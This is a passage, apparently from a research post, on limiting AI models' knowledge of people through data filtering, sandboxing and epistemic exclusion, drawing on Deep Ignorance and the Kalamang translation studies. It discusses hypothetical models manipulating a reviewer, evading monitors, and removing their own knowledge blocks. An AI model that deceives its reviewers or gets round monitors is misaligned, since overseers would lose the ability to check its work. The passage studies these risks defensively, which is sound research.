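By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. Garrabrant told Shah that the closeness between modelling people and manipulating them mattered mostly because the two are so hard to tell apart by looking inside the system. With twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for honest purposes from one that is trying to manipulate them. Garrabrant therefore thought it would be safer to rule out all thinking about people and watch for any sign of it. Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it gets harder as the permitted behaviour comes closer to manipulation.

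The rule is simple to apply as long as the model has no reason to think about people. Once it reads a review form, it has to take in what the reviewer wrote, and a working detector should raise an alarm. The laboratory could ignore alarms while the model is reading, but it would then have to judge which thoughts about people are innocent, which Garrabrant considered hopeless. It would be better to split the job between two runs. The first would read the forms and extract the chemistry, and the second would design the formulation from the extract alone, with any thought about people still triggering an alarm. Garrabrant's rule would then hold for the second run, provided the extract contains nothing about people.

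The rule works less well when the model treats the reviewer as an instrument. To build a detector, developers need examples of the model thinking about people, so they can find what its internal states have in common. A restricted model may have no stable pattern of that kind, in which case the filter would have made detection harder. If the model represents the reviewer as a threshold with some noise, the detector will register thinking about measurement, which it is supposed to allow.

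Garrabrant imagined a check that might cover this case, something like testing whether the system's internal states share information with facts about people. A threshold fitted to one reviewer's decisions shares information with that reviewer, whatever its label. Another participant suggested discounting shared information that follows from physics and general background. Garrabrant said that ordinary mutual information was not the right measure and that the right concept might not have been invented yet, so nobody can build this check today.

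The wording of the task may matter more than any of this. Shah's main claim was that how much a system models people depends mostly on what they ask it to do. With access to the same folder, a model has much less reason to study the reviewer if it is asked to "find a formulation that meets the specification" than if it is asked to "find a formulation that will pass review".

### If another safeguard works anyway

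In 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering a model's training data had lowered its score on questions about harmful subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general tests. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, was less positive about filtering in 2026. Wei said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had made relatively little difference to what models could do. Removing much more had given mixed results, and removing enough to be effective would probably make models much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools.

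Wei gave no figures. A researcher on an independent filtering experiment asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether it had tested the result with textbook questions or longer tasks. Wei's remarks are useful as a report of what one company decided, but they can't establish how well filtering could work.

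A reader of Wei's remarks turned the point about tools into a more general objection. Even if a perfect filter left no trace of the dangerous subject in the model's weights and didn't weaken its other abilities, the model could still find the subject by searching. To stop it, developers would need either a model that chooses not to use what it finds or a monitor that catches it when it does, and either one would make the filter unnecessary.

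The objection is sound if the second safeguard is perfect. Developers whose safeguards are imperfect usually rely on defence in depth, which means using several so that one may catch what another misses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other safeguards in this way. It rates filtering among the most durable protections, because users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned, but warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it gets through retrieval.

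Filtering adds protection on top of a monitor only when it prevents attempts the monitor would miss. Suppose, in another invented example, that an ordinary model would try to get 100 bad formulations past the reviewer in a year, that a monitor would catch 90 of them, and that filtering prevents half of the attempts. If the monitor catches the same share of the rest, five get through instead of ten. If filtering prevents only clumsy attempts that the monitor would have caught anyway, ten still get through, and the objection is correct that the filter adds nothing. If filtering prevents the subtle attempts that the monitor would have missed, perhaps none get through.

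There is some reason to expect the better result for knowledge about people. Persuasion that draws on trained knowledge can be subtle and need not refer to any document, so a monitor may have little to detect. A model that has to rely on a review form at least leaves a record of having opened it. The filter would then mostly remove the attempts that are hardest to catch. The exception is again a model that treats its reviewer as an instrument. The filter leaves the concepts of measurement in place, and the model's behavior looks like calibration, so neither the filter nor the monitor catches it.

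Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers also support the layered approach. One wrong setting disabled both the blocking and the logging, which might have looked like two separate safeguards on paper. No setting can give a restricted model training it never had, although one can give it access to a folder of files.

The most serious problem with the reply is that better models could weaken both layers, monitoring and filtering, at once. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and considers how oversight might degrade as models become more capable. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, argues that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve, because a capable enough model can reason about the missing subject from text in its context. If both layers weaken because models improve, they are likely to fail at around the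 same time, and multiplying their failure rates would make the combination look safer than it is.

### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Most research on filtering is about misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the model might help. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology, argues in a footnote that an attacker who can give a filtered model a search tool could also use that tool without the model, so the model probably adds little.

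The footnote is about uplift, the extra chance of harm that comes from adding the model:

uplift = P(harm | person, search and model) − P(harm | person and search)

The comparison is reassuring if a person with a search engine can already do most of what the person and the model could do together, because the model then adds little.

O'Brien, who worked on the study, no longer finds this argument convincing even for misuse. The argument relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, which gave little obvious help to someone who could already search. A search tool is very different from an agent that can read the results and act on them all night. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, despite already knowing how to code.

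When the worry is the model's own conduct, it is no reassurance that other people can read the same material. The reviewer's colleagues can all read the folder too, but the reviewer is there to check the model's work, and nobody else in the laboratory is trying to slip bad formulations through. The second term is therefore close to zero, and whatever risk there is comes from the model.

The two threats also differ in who controls the model. Someone misusing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, runs it on their own machine, where they can fine-tune it, attach any search tool and keep no log. Resistance to fine-tuning, which Glarou and Jaggi measured, is therefore very important. A laboratory worried about its own model's conduct controls the machine, so it can make good use of logs and limits on reading. Resistance to fine-tuning matters little to it unless it trains the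 model on its own documents by mistake. The case for controlling what a model reads is therefore stronger for the laboratory than in the misuse setting that most of the research addresses.

Wei was judging whether a model with tools could help with weapons. Another participant in the discussion of Wei's remarks argued that sabotage, or getting around a monitor, depends more on what a model can do without tools. If a model had to look up how its monitor works, anyone reading the search log would have advance warning. There would be no such warning if the model had learned this in training, or if it found a description of the monitor in a folder the laboratory had pasted into its context.

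Wei allowed for this distinction and would not rule out filtering training data to reduce threats from the model itself. Wei's example was papers on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its operators. Few legitimate users would miss these papers. The remarks about people in the review forms are similar, because a chemist who needs the test results does not need to know the reviewer's moods.

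There is a little evidence on whether filtering training data changes how a model behaves, as opposed to what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its behaviour improved modestly on a simple test of misalignment. Adding invented text that described AI favourably improved it far more. This is only a loose guide to models that lack knowledge of people, because the missing subject was AI and the model was small. Still, it suggests that removing knowledge is a weak way to change what a model tends to do, and that the case for restricted models should rest on what they are unable to do.

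Even there, choosing what to remove is difficult. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Misleading a reviewer is a narrow behaviour, so a developer who wants to prevent it by filtering would probably do better to remove psychology as a whole. But leaving out psychology is a greater loss than leaving out any other part of human knowledge.

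## The view that the guarantee must cover everything the model can read

A model's answer depends on its weights, its context and its task, and curating the training data controls only the weights. The remaining option is to curate all three. Developers would then apply the rule they used for the training data to every web page the model can open, every file in the laboratory's folder, the wording of each request and any feedback the model receives.

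This restores the guarantee for the system as the laboratory uses it, but it also removes much of the benefit of adding search and files. How much it removes depends on how strictly the developers apply the rule.

### Inputs that octopuses could have supplied

The strictest rule comes from David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad. In *Side-channels* (2022), he argued that developers can stop an AI built for one task from learning particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. They would have to give the training process only inputs that would be "just as likely" in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI, and where atoms obey the Bohr model, an early, mostly superseded picture of the atom. They would also have to run the program in a sandbox with no clock, network access or source of randomness. He did not expect either to happen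 by default.

The sandbox matters because a program that computes a fixed mathematical function gives the same result wherever it runs, so nothing inside it can learn about the outside world except from its inputs. Commenters objected that hardware quirks or cosmic rays might still let something in. Citing a US government study, davidad estimated memory errors at 0.2 to 20 per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3 at one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of errors in the whole run is at most about 0.06. Such accidental leaks are negligible compared with a search tool, which delivers thousands of words at a time.

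The condition on inputs can be written with Bayes' rule. For an input x, let H be the world in which people built the AI and O the one in which octopuses did:

P(H | x) / P(O | x) = [P(x | H) / P(x | O)] × [P(H) / P(O)]

The standard requires the first fraction on the right to equal 1, so that reading x leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose one in ten laboratories in the human world would write a certain battery specification, compared with one in ten thousand in the octopus world. Reading that specification would then make the odds that the builders are human 1,000 times higher.

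If the condition held for every way people might have turned out, and not only for octopuses, the term I(R;P | θ,Q) in the earlier bound would be zero, and reading would add nothing to what the model's output could reveal about people. Nobody can sample from worlds where people turned out differently, but an engineer can still ask whether a given document would look different in them.

The condition has to hold for the whole collection as well as for each item. A table of conductivities may not mention people, but if it covers eleven fluorinated solvents and no ethers, that selection reflects somebody's reasons.

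For davidad, the best example of safe inputs is games of Go that a program plays against itself. A simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects would be riskier but more useful to engineers. He counted CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages often used to train language models, among the datasets he considered "not careful".

He wrote the standard for training, so applying it to a running model extends it, although the ban on network access already excludes web search. The electrolyte model fails the original version immediately, because real conductivity measurements depend on chemistry that Bohr atoms would not reproduce. But a laboratory that only wants to hide people can keep the real chemistry and change only the builders. Even then, almost everything in its folder fails:

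| Text | Verdict | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity of one salt solution | Nearly passes | Human units and a round-numbered temperature |
| The battery specification | Fails | Where the users live and what they fear |
| The log of test results | Fails | Which formulations somebody allowed onto the test bench |
| Review forms | Fail | What the reviewer checks and why |
| Meeting minutes and rota | Fail | Who works there, and when |
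| A journal article | Fails | Its authors, its funders and a human language |

The specification is harder to hide because the model can't do the job without it. The laboratory could draw 999 decoy specifications at random from a wide range, ask the model for a formulation for each of the 1,000, and keep only the answer to the real one. The model would learn very little about which request was real. This would take a thousand times as much computing, and it works only if the real specification doesn't stand out from the decoys.

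The standard also covers only inputs. An AI in a perfect sandbox can still affect people through its output, as davidad pointed out, and the effects may be hard to notice.

### Ignorance that survives reading

Developers could try to control what the model does with a text instead of controlling every text it can read. A restricted model's ignorance is passive, meaning that it doesn't know a subject because nothing taught it, and reading a single page on the subject can end that ignorance. A model with active ignorance would stay ignorant of the subject whatever else it learned, so the laboratory would not need to restrict what it reads.

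Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a limited form of this. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out bounded tasks for a user. The behaviorist kind may model minds only with a set of approved models, and in no more detail than those allow. In the laboratory, the approved models might represent a battery's owner as a current drawn for so many hours, and the reviewer as a fixed 30% chance of acceptance, whatever the formulation. The AI could then read forty review forms for their chemistry and still be unable to represent what the reviewer likes. The hope is that such an AI could not manipulate its programmers but would still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

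Arbital describes two ways to build one. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved model. This requires reliably detecting when the AI is modelling a person, including when it is modelling something that people partly affect. In a laboratory, people partly affect the test log, the price of solvents and the temperature of the room. In the second, developers use only algorithms they understand, and people approve each new subject before the AI may model it. This requires constant vigilance and fails if the AI tries to model a new subject involving people every second.

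The general form of the idea is an *epistemic exclusion*, which Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, defined as a hypothetical limitation that makes an AI not model some part of reality, or model it only in a restricted way. Ideally, the AI would also not want to exceed that limit. At the time, nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would last.

Withholding a fact is difficult because facts are linked. Yudkowsky asks how to make an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the smell in the hall and what you buy on Saturday. He also imagines a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that 9 divides it, so the mathematician would have to avoid adding them. The mathematician would also have to avoid multiplying 3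 by (100 + 10 + 1), and every other calculation that shows 333 is not prime.

An AI under pressure to predict well may also fill the gap with a substitute. Yudkowsky expected many simple solutions to produce something that served the same purpose as a model of the basement without technically being one. For example, suppose the electrolyte model in the laboratory has to predict what the test log will contain next month, and the reviewer has stopped approving anything with a low flash point. The model could learn the reviewer's rule from the log, as a pattern in which formulations with low flash points don't get test results, without representing a reviewer.

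Experiments on hazardous biology have produced something close to active ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal response to a forbidden subject and is meant to leave its other responses intact. Filtered models could use a biology passage in front of them, but models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the passage contained the answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenters combined the passage with fine-tuning. That weakness matters less to a laboratory that controls its own machine, but such a laboratory would still need one set of texts to scramble and another to preserve, and a review form belongs in both. A comment such as "Rejected, 31°C flash point, and I don't believe the second cell" contains both a measurement to preserve and a human habit of mind to scramble.

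To fill the gap, experimenters on the same project had a language model rewrite the forbidden biology papers with false information, then trained models on the result. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the real subject. They suspected that the biology-like text had taught the models enough about the concepts of biology to guess better. Training a model on false psychology to protect the reviewer might have the same problem, since false psychology still contains the concepts of approval, doubt and persuasion.

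In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant pointed to credit scoring, where developers can train a system so that nobody can read an applicant's race from its final layer. He wanted something like that, "and much better than that", for thinking about people. Credit scoring is easier because a dataset can record each applicant's race, while no dataset records how well a model understands its reviewer.

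Even a working exclusion might not last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an imagined AI whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads a science fiction novel and sees a resemblance to its own position. It then notices the block and removes it in case an enemy put it there. This is one imagined case about a different subject, as its author admits, and it requires an AI that can examine and edit its own thinking. The electrolyte model can do little of either. Still, the case suggests that a capable AI might investigate a gap in its knowledge.

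Yudkowsky allowed that a partial exclusion may be good enough, because most practical reasons for an exclusion don't require complete ignorance of one thing and perfect prediction of everything else. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a list of design principles from fiction he co-wrote in 2022, and one of them, "domaining", is a partial exclusion. Under this principle, the AI should learn only what its task needs and keep subjects apart while it works. In the fiction's example, it should not reason about its operators while it works out how to build part of a molecular machine.

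### Libraries, approved sources and locked databases

Developers who can't build active ignorance can still restrict what the model reads without going as far as the octopus standard.

A fixed offline library is the simplest restriction. The laboratory copies, say, 2,000 papers onto its own server, removes the author lists and acknowledgements, and gives the model no other source. The papers still fail davidad's standard because, at 10,000 tokens each, they could in principle carry 340 million bits, far more than the shared folder. The library helps despite its size because the laboratory can inspect it before the model starts, and because nothing in it changes in response to what the model does. It would not contain the battery recall story that the model reached through a chain of web links unless somebody had put it there. The drawback is that the library goes out of date. If a supplier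 changes a solvent's purity in June, a library from May won't mention it.

A laboratory could instead approve certain sources, such as a database of material properties and two chemistry journals, and block the rest. This follows another principle from the dath ilan list, to rule things in instead of ruling things out. Approved sources stay current, but approval usually covers a whole site, and chemistry journals also print editorials, obituaries and letters about peer review. Excluding those would require screening each page, and the accuracy of that screening is a separate question.

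Approval also takes work. A model may need a site during a task that nobody has considered, and a person who gets forty such requests an hour will probably start to approve them without looking, as in Arbital's example of a new subject every second. The decisions also give the model information about the reviewer. If the laboratory refuses every source on solvent toxicity and allows every source on conductivity, the pattern reveals what worries the reviewer.

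A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* describes a third arrangement, in which a filtered model's ability to use what it reads is an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could leave the dangerous knowledge out of training, store it in separate databases, and open those databases only when the model is working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher and a stranger would use the same weights, but the model could read the databases only when working for the researcher.

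Checking who is asking would not help with knowledge about people, because the model could tailor its work to the reviewer even if the user is trustworthy. Granting access to the database by task would make more sense. A run that writes the safety leaflet could read about how people misunderstand warnings, but a run that proposes formulations for review could not. The laboratory would also have to prevent the second run from reading the first run's notes.

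### What the model could no longer do

Isolation itself may have few drawbacks. *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post that took up davidad's standard two weeks later, predicted no loss of performance. But davidad had claimed this only for running the program deterministically. The drawbacks come from restricting the model's inputs, and they are large.

Some science needs little knowledge of people. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a model could help find a molecule that blocks an enzyme. It could not determine whether the drug should be a daily pill or a monthly injection, because that depends on how often patients forget pills. It would also be poorly suited to designing a painkiller trial, where the main measurement is patients' reports of their pain.

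Products have the same problem. People charge laptops overnight on a duvet, with whatever charger was cheapest. An engineer can translate this into limits the electrolyte model can use, such as four hours at 60°C and a voltage 10% too high. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for this kind of translation, done either by people alone or by systems that don't model people. But the engineer has to think of the duvet first, whereas a model with knowledge of people might have flagged it.

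The restriction may also make the model worse at reasoning in general. Kumar and Garrabrant accepted that imitating some parts of human thought might be the best way to perform well, and that those parts could contain a lot of information about human preferences. Shah would probably have bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning in general without learning it from people. The alternative he saw was something like evolution, in which the system discovers how to reason by trial and error, and he thought learning from people would usually win because it was so much easier.

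Developers who accept these losses have to compete with others who don't. *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) raised no technical objection to isolation but gave up on it for this sort of reason. Microsoft and OpenAI had already put what appeared to be GPT-4 into the Bing search engine with direct internet access, and free software let anyone else do the same. A reader commenting under Arbital's entry makes a similar point about the behaviorist genie, and would find it shocking if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety unless the world had become very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed.

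The same commenter also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is already badly wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up in some other way. This is a good objection to using ignorance as a cure for bad goals, but a weaker one to the audit argument, which doesn't depend on the AI having bad goals.

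The competition objection is weaker if isolation applies only to some of the work. The laboratory could use an ordinary model with search for most tasks and an isolated one for designs it can check well only by asking the reviewer. Those designs may be a small part of the total, but they are likely to be the difficult and valuable ones, for which the laboratory would be most tempted to use the best available model.

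### Overseers as a source of knowledge

If the guarantee covers everything that reaches the model, it has to cover what the model learns from the people who supervise it. Shah considered this the main counterargument to avoiding human models. A system whose reasoning people oversee is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them, so a developer who insists on keeping it ignorant of people gives up a kind of oversight that could make it much safer.

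Garrabrant and Shah worked out the details in the conversation that Bensinger published. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people. For example, a test bench may measure that a cell kept 91% of its capacity, and that measurement doesn't depend on who reads it. Feedback on the process, meaning how the system reached its answer, depends on people's own judgement because nobody has a neutral standard of good reasoning, so the system picks up information about that judgement. Shah guessed that process feedback would increase the human information in a physics system about tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, which already contains a lot of human information, he guessed an increase of about 1%. The objection is therefore most serious for the scientific systems that are the best candidates for restriction.

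Forty review forms that each record only a decision to accept or reject carry at most 40 bits in total. If each form also has 300 words of reasons, or about 375 tokens, the forty forms can carry up to 255,000 bits at 17 bits per token. Most of that capacity goes unused, but the reasons would still teach the model about the reviewer as well as how to design better electrolytes.

Without process feedback, there is a different risk. The system may develop a way of reasoning that nobody understands, and its good results so far don't show how it will behave on a new problem. Garrabrant accepted this. He thought the two risks were different enough in kind that researchers should work on both, and that human-free approaches were more neglected. Shah agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales, but thought a plan built on human oversight was more than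 a hundred times as likely to work.

A laboratory could let an overseer watch the model without teaching it. The overseer would read the model's reasoning and logs and could stop a run, but the model would receive only numbers from the test bench. This keeps some of the benefit of oversight, and it is enough for Garrabrant's own proposal to watch for any thought about people. The separation is incomplete, because somebody will eventually change the instructions or retrain the model in response to what the overseer saw, which is the slow outer loop of the original argument. The larger drawback is lower-quality work. If the overseer sees that the model has misread a conductivity curve, the rule against feedback on its reasoning prevents anyone from telling it, and the model may misread the next curve in the same way.

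## Does reading about people give a model what training on them would have given?

The three views disagree about how much a restricted model gains from what it reads. If it can learn as much about people from reading forty review forms as it would have from training on a huge quantity of human writing, curating the training data achieves very little once the model can open the folder. If it learns much less from the forms, the restriction still protects the audit to some extent.

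Whether reading can replace training probably depends on what the model is missing. It may lack a single fact about a person, such as the flash point below which the reviewer rejects a formulation, or a general rule, such as the tendency of tired people to accept the default option. It may also lack the ability to predict what somebody will probably do in a situation that no document covers. The evidence that reading restores these is good for facts, mixed for rules and limited for prediction. None of it comes from a model trained without text about people, so all of it requires some extrapolation from biology, languages or programming.

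### Single facts

The best evidence on facts comes from *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien, Casper and eight colleagues trained language models from scratch, some with text on hazardous biology and some with that text filtered out. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with extra science and instructional text in the last 50 billion. The models had the same design and settings, so any difference in their scores is very likely due to the filtering.

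The filter was crude and relied on a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which a language model produced from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. The strong version dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, or roughly 35 million. The weak version differed only in the final stage of training, where a small classifier checked the documents that the blocklist had caught and kept nearly half of them in the training data.

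EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the models' download page, lists their closed-book scores on a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four possible answers. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt includes all four, while in the completion format the model rates each one separately, so it can't compare them. The last column gives scores on a broad exam covering 57 subjects.

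| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | Broad exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% |

Guessing would score 25%. In the completion format, the filters removed most or all of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. In multiple choice, the filtered models kept half of that lead or slightly more, though probably not because they knew the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. The experimenters removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but the options in the remaining questions may still contain some clues.

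For the open-book test, the experimenters took 1,000 abstracts from papers on the filtered subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered every question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that they fell slightly short because the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the context.

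An abstract is only a few hundred words long. The experimenters also trained the filtered models further on the hazardous papers, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and those models still scored below the unfiltered one on the public test. The effects of the abstract and the training can't be compared directly, because the two results come from different sets of questions and the abstract contained the answer. In another test, the experimenters filled the context with sixteen solved questions on the same subject, none of which answered the new ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering held up fairly well against this, especially in the completion format. The abstract seems to have given the model an answer without teaching it much about the subject.

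Circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's response to a forbidden subject, blocked the open-book answers. It adjusts small add-on components at six of the model's layers so that harmless text produces the same internal activity as before, while forbidden text produces activity at right angles to the original. None of the defences the experimenters tried withstood every combined attack. Circuit breaking alone was also easy to undo by accident, because further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly reversed it in the unfiltered model. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

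The main limit of the open-book test is that each abstract made its question trivial, as if a search tool always found the right passage and never returned anything misleading or contradictory. The test therefore measures whether a model can copy a fact from a page, which the filtered models could do, but not whether it can acquire a skill from one. Suppose the laboratory's minutes record that the reviewer now wants a flash point of at least 40°C. Any model that can copy can state the threshold and propose a formulation that flashes at 41°C. But it can't copy an answer to whether the reviewer would accept 38°C in exchange for outstanding conductivity, because nobody has written that down.

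A reader of O'Brien's summary of the experiment asked whether anyone had tried to get at the missing knowledge indirectly, as in the bomb example from *UnUnlearning*. The open-book questions don't test this. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was somewhat worried that the paper had made filtering look too effective. O'Brien thought a robust defence would have to stop a model both from learning the subject in training and from reasoning about it in context.

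The open-book result probably carries over to facts about operators. A restricted model has lost far more than one narrow branch of biology, but copying a threshold from the minutes takes very little knowledge of people. The result is a weaker guide to psychology. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts its success in filtering out scientific facts with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic language, which produced models that were sometimes easier to attack. The experimenters guess that precise facts come from a small subset of the training documents, which a filter can find, while general tendencies don't require precise knowledge. Much of what a model knows about people is spread across its training data, as those tendencies are, so a single document seems unlikely to restore it.

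### General rules

A psychology textbook consists largely of general rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether a restricted model could learn from one, but researchers have run similar experiments with grammar books.

Kalamang is a recently documented language that was not in language models' training data. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang to read and reported that the models could then translate between Kalamang and English. This looked like a clear case of learning a skill from a description.

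Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book helped with translation. They separated the grammatical explanations from the Kalamang sentences and words that came with English translations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the model's translation overlaps with a reference translation in characters and words.

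| What the model read | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five matching examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of its benefit. Adding the explanations very slightly lowered the score for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their conditions, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the context, and the explanations include some Kalamang words. That is probably also why giving the model only the explanations was better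 than giving it nothing.

Rules helped a little with tasks that were more directly about grammar. Gemini had to pick the genuine Kalamang sentence over a scrambled copy in one task, and label the meaning or grammatical role of each part of a word in another. It did best at both with the translated examples plus a standardised list of the language's features, such as its word order. On the labelling task, this combination scored 46.1%, against 45.4% for the examples alone, 40.1% for the whole book and 21.0% for the explanations alone. So the form of the rules mattered, and prose written for linguists was a poor way to present them.

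The unlearning experiments by Zhao and colleagues give more reason to think explanations help, since step-by-step text did much to make up for a missing algorithm. But an algorithm specifies what to do at every step. A model that has read about tired people accepting the default still has to recognise tiredness in a curt comment written at six in the evening, and then decide whether it outweighs the reviewer's dislike of single-cell results. Rules of psychology seem closer to rules of grammar, in that most of the difficulty is in applying them.

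Like the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Gemini had plenty of relevant background. It already knew many languages, so it could recognise a verb or an object when the book described one. A restricted model reading its first chapter of psychology has no comparable background, so the Kalamang result, if anything, overstates what it would learn from the chapter. But Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and current models may learn much more from an explanation. The Kalamang test also used only 100 sentences. The experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that reading restores general rules in a usable form, but they can't settle the question.

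### Fluent prediction

In the last row of the Kalamang table, Gemini translated into Kalamang better with five matching examples for each word in the sentence, about 800 tokens in total, than with the whole book. This result is less comforting for a laboratory, because the model acquired some skill at a new task from very little text.

Review forms are more like the translated examples than the explanations, because each form pairs a formulation with the reviewer's decision, as each example pairs a Kalamang sentence with its English meaning. A search of the laboratory's folder also selects passages much as the experimenters did, by how closely they match the request. If the electrolyte model can retrieve the decisions on the formulations most like its own, a handful of forms may be nearly as useful as the whole folder. Limiting how much the model reads would then do little to protect the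 audit.

A score in the thirties is still far from fluency. Aycock and colleagues ran the same tests on two languages in Gemini's training data, Nepali and Guarani, the latter probably present in small amounts. Without any reference material, Gemini scored 65.2 from Nepali into English and 41.3 from Guarani, compared with 34.4 from Kalamang with the whole book. In the other direction, it scored 42.5 into Nepali and 26.6 into Guarani, lower than its 34.4 into Kalamang. These comparisons are rough because the test sentences were different, and the Kalamang ones were short and easy. They suggest that one book brought Gemini somewhere near the level that light training would have given it, but well below the level of heavier training, and ordinary models have had extremely heavy training on people.

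Levine and colleagues' pre-1931 model, talkie, has a gap more like a restricted model's, because a whole subject is missing. It learned very little programming from a few Python functions in its context. On core tests of language understanding and numeracy, however, it performed much like its web-trained twin, which had used the same amount of computing. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but its lead roughly halved once Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Talkie's difficulty with programming is therefore unlikely to be due to general weakness alone, although badly scanned books probably held it back too.

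Further training produced a very different result. A developer who publishes as ricdomolm trained talkie on 100,000 recorded sessions of AI agents doing software engineering. The new model, *talkie-1930-coder*, solved an average of 20 out of 446 realistic software problems (4.5%) over five runs. The modern twin solved 5.75% after similar training, according to *talkie-web-coder*, the model's page on the hosting site Featherless AI. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the two scores.

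Both scores are so low that a real difference could be hard to detect, and the problems differ from those talkie attempted after reading a few functions. Still, training on many worked sessions seems to have closed much of a gap that remained large with only a few examples in the context. If the same is true of knowledge of people, a laboratory that fine-tuned its restricted model on years of recorded reviews would lose far more of the protection than one that let the model read some of them.

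The evidence on fluent prediction therefore depends on how broad the prediction has to be. The Kalamang examples suggest that reading might make a model moderately good at a narrow task, such as predicting one reviewer's decisions on one kind of formulation. No experiment suggests that a model could learn a much broader task from a few documents, such as predicting how an unfamiliar manager will react to bad news.

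### The same text, read or trained on

Talkie reading a few functions differs from training on 100,000 sessions in both the method of learning and the amount of text. Aycock and colleagues came closer to isolating the method. They trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the grammar book's example sentences, and put the same sentences in Gemini's context. NLLB scored higher translating into Kalamang (34.2 to 26.6), and Gemini scored higher translating into English (33.1 to 28.6).

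These are different models, but Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini itself on the sentences, and it did worse than when it simply read them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the opposite pattern when translating into Kalamang. It scored 18.5 after fine-tuning, while a related version that read the sentences scored 7.3. The two scored almost the same when translating into English.

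So when the amount of text is small, a model can do about as well by reading it as by training on it, and sometimes better. This agrees with the earlier finding that large models sometimes generalised better from facts in their context than from fine-tuning on the same facts. It also gives some support to the claim in *UnUnlearning* that a suitable prompt can replace the missing training.

But leaving people out of the training data removes an enormous amount of text. Suppose developers removed 300 billion tokens, and the model later read 10 million tokens about people over a long project. It would have read one token for every 30,000 removed. Even if it learned as much from each page as it would have in training, it would still know far less about people in general than an ordinary model.

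The calculation is less reassuring for operator information, since perhaps none of those 300 billion tokens concerned this reviewer. A few thousand tokens from the folder could help a model predict the reviewer more than most of what the developers removed. Reading can therefore give a model a good understanding of one person even if it still understands people in general poorly.

### The missing experiment

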